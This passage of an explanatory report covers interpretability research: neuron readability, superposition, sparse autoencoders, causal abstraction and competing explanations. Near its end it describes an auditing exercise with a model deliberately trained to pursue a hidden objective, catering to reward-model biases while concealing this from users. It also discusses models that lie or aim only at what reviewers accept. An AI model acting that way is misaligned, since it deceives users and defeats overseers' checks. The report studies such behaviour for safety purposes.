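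## Are a network's own parts readable?

Circuit tracing replaces a model's MLPs with a learned dictionary of features because most researchers had come to think that neurons were too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, helped persuade them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he said that he had misread the evidence. He now thinks training leaves most neurons with recognisable functions. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly and avoid the errors that come from replacing its MLPs.

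### Neurons that seem to have several jobs

The early evidence from language models was discouraging. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Later that year, a rater for Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* gave neurons in a one-layer language model scores out of 14 for how well they could be explained. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

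The inputs that activate a polysemantic neuron may seem unrelated only because the observer doesn't know what connects them. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, for example, a neuron could respond most strongly to 0, 29, 42, 71 and 84. These five numbers are neighbours on the circle for the network's key frequency of 35, but they look unrelated to an observer who hasn't arranged them that way.

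The other possibility is superposition, the hypothesis that the things a neuron responds to really are unrelated and share it only because the network has too few neurons to give each its own.

### How features could share space

In 2022 Anthropic researchers built a toy model to find out when a network would store more features than it has dimensions. The model squeezes a list of feature values, x, into a shorter vector, h, and then tries to recover the list:

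h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction assigned to one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h lies along each direction. b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

Three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose each feature is either off (0) or on (1), and b is zero.

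- If only the first feature is on, h = (1, 0). Measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the negative values, so the model recovers 1, 0, 0 exactly.
- If the first two are on, h = (0.5, 0.87). The measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model recovers 0.5, 0.5, 0. The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
- If all three are on, they cancel out and h = (0, 0). The model recovers nothing, and the error is 3.

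The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and ignore the third, which gives an error of 1 whenever the third is on. The table compares the average errors when the features turn on independently.

| How often each feature is on | Three features share two dimensions | One feature is left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 10% of the time | 0.0165 | 0.1 |
| 90% of the time | 2.3 | 0.9 |

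Rare features can share space with little interference because they are seldom active at the same time. When the toy model was trained with five features and two dimensions, it represented only the two most important features if all five were always active, but it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon, if they were rare. Larger vectors can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

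The toy model applies no rule to the individual entries of h, so h is more like a transformer's running vector than like its neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks something like superposition happens in the running vector but not in the neurons. She reasons that the running vector needs compression much more because all the layers have to write to it, and that overlap everywhere would create too much noise. She also cites work by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, whose method for splitting up a four-layer model's parameters found fewer working parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, the toy model could be correct about how networks store information and still be the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons.

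### Translating a network with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who accepted superposition needed a way to separate the overlapping features, and most of them chose sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder of this kind takes a vector of activations, x, and computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The list f has many more entries than x, often tens or hundreds of times as many. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of f sets how much of that direction to use in the reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b and c to minimise:

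‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second, scaled by λ, penalises use of the dictionary, which pushes most entries of f to zero. Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. They work out what each one represents afterwards, usually from the texts on which it is active.

In the first results, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron scored 0. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with that feature set artificially high. Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety* recommends this version as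 an intuitive introduction to what such features can do.

Researchers soon found faults. Barez and colleagues list dead features, which never activate, and duplicated ones. Features can also differ between autoencoders that started from different random numbers, which is a problem for a method meant to find the network's own units. The penalty causes another fault, called absorption. Suppose a network represents "city" and "Oakland" as two directions of length 1, at right angles, and both are present on the word "Oakland". Using a dictionary entry for each incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single entry pointing along the diagonal incurs only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours an "Oakland" entry that already includes "city". The "city" entry then does not activate on "Oakland", so someone who relied on it to detect cities would miss this one.

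Readable features are also weaker evidence than they seem. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and, using standard statistics, found regions that appeared to respond.

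The reconstruction error can make a model much worse at predicting text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the running vector at one layer with an autoencoder's output usually left the model no better at this than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit may require autoencoders at several layers, which could increase the damage.

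Researchers often reported the damage in a way that made it look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.2 when the autoencoder's output replaces a layer's activations and to 12 when those activations are deleted. Researchers would then report that the autoencoder preserves (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2), or 98%, of what the activations contribute. But text is partly unpredictable, so suppose that even unlimited training could not reduce the loss below 1.5. The autoencoder has then raised the avoidable loss from 0.5 to 0.7, or by 40%. If avoidable loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, training the model with about a tenth of the compute would have the same effect. Doubling the avoidable loss would correspond to using about a hundredth.

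Gao, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, agreed in a reply to Bushnaq that comparisons with deletion give misleadingly large numbers. Nanda also thought this seemed true, but said that converting to compute is difficult because it requires the right scaling curve for each model.

### The car and cat neuron, reconsidered

These drawbacks would be worth accepting if neurons really were unreadable. Cammarata's essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, starts with the two examples from image models that did the most to convince researchers that neurons are unreadable.

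The first is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah's team had studied such neurons partly with synthetic images, which a program produces by adjusting pixels to maximize the activation. Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, describes Cammarata's reinterpretation in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). The training photographs contained many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata made the program stay closer to the way real photographs excite the neuron, and also looked at what lowers its activation most. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat raised the activation, while balls, wheels and round faces lowered it. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape.

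The second example is a circuit in which a car feature spreads over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and interpreted it as superposition. On that view, the network represented the car across unrelated neurons, and a later layer could recover it from their combination. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect things that face the camera and look symmetrical, which helps in recognising both dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the shape that superposition requires.

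The V-shape account explains what inhibits the neuron as well as what excites it. But Cammarata found the pattern by looking at the neuron's responses, and someone who looks at enough pictures will often find something they share. A better test would be to collect new V-shaped and round objects unrelated to animals or vehicles, and predict the neuron's response to each before running the network.

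### A vision network that became easier to read

Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He blames the network's design, which made the later layers overflow, and the poor tools they used. He trained a new version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while the larger ones have neurons for particular kinds.

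Superposition instead predicts that small networks should save space by combining unrelated things. Leiphone describes a more extreme version of the experiment, in which Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 that signals can't bypass from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were still readable, but each had a broader role. One replaced about ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

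This seems the essay's best evidence from images, because the two theories predict different results. But it is a fairly easy test of superposition, since curves and circles appear in most photographs and the toy model predicts sharing only among features that are rarely active. Squeezing a layer that recognises hundreds of rare objects would be a harder test.

### How a neuron spreads into new territory

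Many neurons respond to a strange assortment of things. Cammarata's explanation is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new responses during training as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a vision example from Leiphone, a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers might spread to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. Anyone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

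With enough intermediate steps, people can connect almost any two things, so a chain like this proves little if someone invents it afterwards. Saved copies of a network from different stages of training provide better evidence, because they can show whether "diy" excited the neuron before "do it yourself" did. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow and found the same pattern everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too were spreading to neighbouring concepts.

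Knowing one of a neuron's responses gives no clue to the rest if the network combined unrelated things merely because they don't interfere with each other, but if the responses developed from one another, a reader who knows one can look for the others among related things.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Language models are the more important case. Cammarata and his colleagues used AI agents and other new tools to study neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this kind of model computes two weighted sums of its input, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two directions poles and treats them separately.

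| Estimated share of poles | What the preliminary audits found |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2% to 4% | Not yet understood |

Cammarata warns that the first figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations tends to add related subjects. Some apparent second jobs came from a flawed tool that examined only the preceding text, and so missed that the *Titanic* neuron is also active when the next word is likely to be "boat". When he checked small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

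The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different models and criteria. The 2023 project required a description to account for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation. The 2026 audit split each neuron into two poles and checked whether each had one main job. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but says reducing a network to a single score isn't very important.

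### What the critics said

Many people online were enthusiastic about the essay, and one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, also relays criticism from three specialists. Potts said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood by anyone, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

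Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that he was not offering a full solution. He also accepted that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose strong activations have a recognisable subject. Hilton's organisation, ARC, counts a network as explained only when someone can deduce its accuracy from its parameters, and by that standard researchers have not yet explained a network with 16 neurons. Potts's first complaint was fair in October, because the essay offered preliminary audits and promised the technical results later. Goodfire published some of those results in November, and by then several other groups had their own measurements.

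### Other studies of neurons

Researchers at the AI lab Transluce had defended neurons as units of analysis about a year before Cammarata. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers ranked the units of each kind by estimated effect, kept the top few, fixed the rest at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

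Earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons in two ways. First, they used the numbers that an MLP writes to the running vector, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron. Measuring the neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they estimated each unit's effect with a noisy method, and a better one closed the remaining gap. With both changes, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error and need no extra training.

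These results weaken the practical case for sparse autoencoders, but they don't show that each neuron represents a single concept, because a circuit can be small even if every neuron in it is polysemantic.

Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined neurons' jobs more directly. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many "experts" and sends each token to only a few. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each token, the loss rose by 2.9%. They then looked at which components drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped these uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

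AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested these in three ways:

- A model that saw only the description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active. Substituting these predictions repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
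- A model wrote new passages that excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is the most persuasive because it required predictions about text the neuron had never processed. The first is easier to pass than it sounds. If a neuron responds to avalanches, the incorrect description "text about mountains" would still distinguish the passages that activate it from random text almost perfectly.

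A 2.9% rise in loss is also more serious than it looks. For the imaginary model with a loss of 2.0, of which 0.5 is avoidable, it would be equivalent to training with about half the compute.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the ablation on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the three other families of dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

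Goodfire's figure also leaves out one expert that processes every token. According to inneratom-ai, including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted before they reached the experts. Nobody has yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested.

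The rising numbers give some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's picture of countless small influences, though they don't contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable. Covering a single token would take nearly three million words if each of 286,000 neurons had a ten-word label.

### From a neuron's label to the network's computation

Most labels describe the text that activates a neuron and leave out its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the score of the word "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see hacking and the Bible and call the neuron polysemantic. An earlier automated description of when it activates did not mention John.

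Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the running vector. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

Combinations of neurons seem unavoidable in any case. Olah's example of coffee shops and street corners suggested that Claude represents over a billion features. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so if it represents anywhere near as many features, it can't have a neuron for each one. It could represent a particular café through neurons for coffee, for a neighbourhood and for part of a name. Even if each of these neurons were perfectly readable, a researcher would still have to work out how later layers distinguish this café from the one across the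 street.

Much about a network can remain unknown even after most of its neurons have been described well. Simple formulas described most of the neurons in the adding network, yet researchers misunderstood how those neurons combine numbers until later studies corrected them. Similarly, engineers know exactly what each of the 6502 chip's 3,510 transistors does, but nobody could learn how the chip runs Donkey Kong from a list of them.

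Readable neurons would still help a great deal, because an explanation made of them needs no dictionary and leaves no error nodes. But a description such as "responds to the *Titanic*" doesn't explain how the neuron distinguishes the ship from the film, or what the model does with the result. It also leaves out the attention heads. Most of the essay's evidence is about describing what neurons respond to, which comes before explaining the algorithm.

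### Tests that could decide it

Cammarata's 90% figure needs a blind test by people with no stake in it. They would fix the threshold for weak activations in advance and label a random sample of neurons. They would then label random directions in the same network and neurons from an untrained one, without knowing which was which. If the random directions got equally convincing labels, the labels would reflect the labellers more than the network. In November 2026 inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the figure.

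The choice of text matters as much as the choice of neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, developers' instructions to their models, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Safety depends heavily on such cases. The scrambled malware request that defeated circuit tracing would be a good place to start, since a graph made of neurons can't fill up with error nodes. If the descriptions of the neurons active on that request still held, a researcher might be able to find out why Claude refused it. If they didn't, the 90% figure would apply only to text on which models rarely behave unexpectedly.

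To test superposition itself, researchers could search systematically for the kind of circuit that Cammarata says nobody has found since 2019, in which a network spreads a feature over unrelated neurons and a later component recovers it from the combination. A few clear cases in a modern language model would show that some neurons can't be read directly. Researchers could also shrink the MLPs of a small language model, as Cammarata did with InceptionV1, and check whether rare subjects share neurons with related subjects or with whatever subjects happen not to interfere. If a thorough search found no such circuits, and neurons in the shrunken model covered broader but still coherent subjects, it would be hard to defend superposition as the main reason that neurons look polysemantic.

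## When is an explanation the network's own algorithm?

Even with a perfect label for every neuron, researchers would still not know which algorithm the neurons run together. They have no source code to check against, so they need another way to tell a network's own algorithm from one that only gives the same answers. It isn't obvious that every network has just one algorithm. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

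### Matching an algorithm to a network

The usual test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm A, maps each of its variables to some of the activations of the network N, and intervenes on both. While A processes an input x, the researcher replaces a variable v with the value it has on another input, x′. In the network, the researcher replaces the matching activations with the ones N produces on x′. The algorithm describes the network if, for every variable and every pair of inputs:

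N(x, with v taken from x′) = A(x, with v taken from x′)

This is activation patching, with the algorithm predicting the result of each patch.

A left-first algorithm for the sum a + b + c computes s = a + b and then s + c. A right-first algorithm computes t = b + c and then a + t. They always give the same answer, so nobody can tell them apart from outputs alone. An example network has two hidden neurons, one holding a + b and the other holding c, and adds them to get its output. We run it on two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 40).

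- While the left-first algorithm processes 1, 2, 3, replace s with its value on the other input, 30. The result is 30 + 3 = 33.
- In the network, replace the activation of the neuron that holds a + b with 30. The output is also 33.
- In the right-first algorithm, replace t with its value on the other input, 60. The result is 1 + 60 = 61.
- In the network, replacing one neuron's activation gives 33 or 43, and replacing both gives 70. Nothing gives 61.

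Of the two algorithms, only the left-first one describes this network. But suppose the hidden layer instead had three neurons that copy a, b and c, and the output added all three. If the neurons for a and b together stand for s, replacing them gives 10 + 20 + 3 = 33, as the left-first algorithm predicts. If the neurons for b and c together stand for t, replacing them gives 1 + 20 + 40 = 61, as the right-first algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass for every pair of inputs, although the network adds the three numbers in one step, without computing either partial sum.

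In trained networks, variables rarely line up with neurons so neatly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that learned to compare two pairs of objects and report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no set of neurons that matched these results, but they did find a match after rotating the activations, so that each variable corresponded to weighted combinations of neurons. Geiger and his co-authors therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the two match after a suitable recoding of the activations. A computer can search for the recoding by gradient descent, but the main difficulty is deciding which recodings are suitable.

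### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to list every explanation of a network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit.

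The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. Reading each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that matched them under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

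Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone.

These counts probably make the problem look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network with spare capacity may do the same calculation in two places, in which case both explanations are true. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four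 functions. A language model does far more than four things with the same parameters, which ought to rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

### When the mapping does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it if researchers may use any recoding at all. The main assumption is that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input. The recoding can then act as an enormous lookup table that contains, for every combination of inputs, activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output, and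 that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The researchers also tried this in practice, using small neural networks as recodings and sentences like the one about Mary and John as the task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible recoding, the algorithm matched language models with random parameters almost perfectly, although those models can't do the task. The recoding had evidently learned the task itself, as a powerful enough probe can. With a linear recoding, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

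Geiger and his co-authors recognise an old philosophical problem here. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, it is trivial to claim that something runs a program. Philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the mapping to preserve cause-and-effect relations, but the claim is still trivial because Sutter and colleagues' recodings meet that requirement.

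Even linear recodings can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search for a variable can join two unrelated directions. Suppose a network represents the subject of a sentence with two numbers, (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman". The first number records gender. Only the second affects the verb, which is plural if that number is positive. Copying either number alone from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man leaves the verb singular. But copying the component along the diagonal between the two directions adds 3 to both numbers, giving (0, 2), and the network writes "the man are". Someone who saw only this intervention might conclude that the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

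The researchers found a direction like this in Pythia-1B, a small open model. They also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B keeps a variable for carrying a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. They found a linear recoding under which replacing this variable changed the answer by ten, as the hypothesis predicts. But when they removed the two directions that the recoding used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model probably doesn't need those directions for addition, unless other components made up for the loss.

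### When other components take over

When one part of a network is changed, other parts can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer, and late MLPs that normally lower that answer's score lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes offset about 70% of the lost contribution. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which other researchers had suspected was the reason models learn to compensate.

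Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

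Part of the repair is a side effect of rescaling. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the running vector by a measure of its size. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher removes the 3, the length falls to 4 and the second entry rises from 0.8 to 1, although no other component has taken over the removed one's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains up to about 30% of the repair. Some of the rest comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

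Self-repair makes it hard to say what a component is for. If a head contributes a lot but removing it changes nothing, people could reasonably call it important or unnecessary. In the circuit for Mary and John, the "backup" heads seemed to act only when the main ones failed. Rushing and Nanda point out that on more varied text the same heads sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed, so the label "backup" may reflect the experiment more than what the heads normally do.

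Repair is usually incomplete, so ablation still finds most of the components that matter a lot. It is much less reliable for showing that a component doesn't matter, and an argument that a network has no mechanism for some behaviour depends on showing this.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Most researchers use only linear recodings, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations and can easily use anything a weighted sum can recover. The gender example shows that this restriction isn't enough, and Sutter and colleagues suggest a further check. When they looked for a real feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, the direction that separated the sentences could also be the one that changed the verb, whereas in the gender case the two directions were perpendicular.

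Allowing only linear recodings can also rule out the network's real algorithm. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its length for the symbol's position, and no linear recoding can separate the two. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored in a non-linear way in a large language model, but if such variables exist, a search limited to linear recodings will miss them. Allowing any recoding doesn't solve the problem, because researchers will then find whatever algorithm they were looking for. Reverse-engineering a network completely therefore requires a good theory of how networks encode information.

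People with smaller goals can sometimes manage without knowing the network's own algorithm. The diagonal direction would work for steering because it changes the verb, regardless of how the network normally chooses it. But it would be a bad monitor, because someone who used it to predict the verb would expect "are" after every mention of a woman.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always settle which one is right. The left-first and right-first algorithms, for example, are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity didn't identify a single best explanation. It is also unclear how to weigh a simple recoding with a few errors against a complicated one with none.

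Predictions on new inputs are a better test. Sutter and colleagues' flexible recoding failed on names that were not in its training examples, which suggests that it had memorised those examples. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, the same method should work for a pair of arrows. They also cite work in which researchers asked a language model whether a price lay between two numbers. Variables found with linear recodings helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly on variants of the task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

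This standard should appeal to both camps. Google DeepMind's team already wants explanations that predict behaviour, and supporters of complete reverse-engineering need theirs to hold on untested inputs. But the standard can't distinguish between explanations that agree on every input, such as the two algorithms for a sum.

### Asking for every step to match

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard. They say a network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of how it uses the structure it has learned to get from input to output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this account layer by layer, not just in its outputs. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are about the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace causes step by step, and are falsifiable.

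By this standard, neither algorithm faithfully describes the network that copies a, b and c, because both include a partial sum that the network never computes. "Add all three" describes it better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, which would give complete reverse-engineering a definite target.

It is hard to decide how closely an explanation's steps must match the network's. A list of every parameter and activation matches perfectly but explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to compress what they describe, but people can disagree about what to leave out. They also still need their conjecture of explanatory optimism, because even if a network had exactly one algorithm, people might not be able to follow it.

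### Whether two networks share an algorithm

It may be possible to tell that two networks work the same way without knowing how either works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. They then measure how well a linear mapping translates one network's activations into another's. If a network is about as similar to the other network as to its own variants, the two probably share an interpretation. The method gives a score from 0 to 1.

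They tested this on transformers they built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six methods sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Networks that used the same method scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods, but 0.01 between sorting and counting.

Sun and Toneva also compared language models on the task with Mary and John. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The largest Pythia model compared, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched one with 160 million, so researchers could save a lot of work, especially on complete reverse-engineering, by studying the small model and applying the result to the large one.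 But the method relies on linear similarity. On this task, Sun and Toneva also used known circuits to decide which parts they could safely change, so the method may be much harder to use on a behaviour nobody has studied.

Whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the level of detail. Sorting a list in ascending order and sorting it in descending order are different algorithms if each step matters, but the same algorithm if the only question is whether the network sorts. Sun and Toneva found that attempts to define equivalence without choosing a level of detail gave absurd results. If they are right, there is no single answer to which algorithm a network runs until someone chooses that level.

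### Living with several accounts

Some people would accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever makes a problem easier. An engineer who wants to stop a model from flattering users could likewise use any account that correctly predicts what an intervention will do. Accepting several explanations suits the pragmatic approach, and it is less of a problem for supporters of complete reverse-engineering than it might seem. If an account correctly predicted a network's answer to every possible prompt, it wouldn't matter that another account did so too.

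Olah wants to rule out deliberate lies, which is harder to do this way. Whether a false answer is a lie depends on what the network represents as true, and two accounts of the network could predict the same answers but differ on that.

The choice between accounts also matters when nobody can check the predictions. Suppose one account of a model has a variable for "this is true", and another has a variable for "a reviewer would accept this". If reviewers catch every mistake in the test prompts, the two variables always have the same value on those prompts, and both accounts could pass every intervention. The accounts would make different predictions only about questions too hard for the reviewers, where people most want to know whether to trust the model.

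## What has partial understanding made possible?

Nobody yet has a complete account of any large language model, so people who want to use knowledge of its internals have to work with fragments, such as a direction for one concept or a few intermediate steps. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Whether a given fragment does so depends on whether people could have learned or done the same thing by prompting the model and reading its answers.

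### The search for a hidden objective

Amodei describes an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which a "red team" deliberately introduced a problem into a model and several "blue teams" tried to work out what it was. The model had a hidden objective involving reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its training had led it to believe that reward models have certain fixed biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. It catered to these biases and hid this from users. The exercise compared black-box access, which allows people only to prompt a model, with white-box access to its internals.

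More than one team found the problem, and Amodei reports that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. So the tools can help, but this doesn't show they were necessary. A team that can examine a model's activations can usually also talk to the model, so we would need to check whether similar teams do worse without the tools. With a few teams of differing skill, even a clear difference could be luck.

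The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas someone auditing a new model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is.

### A model that recognises the test

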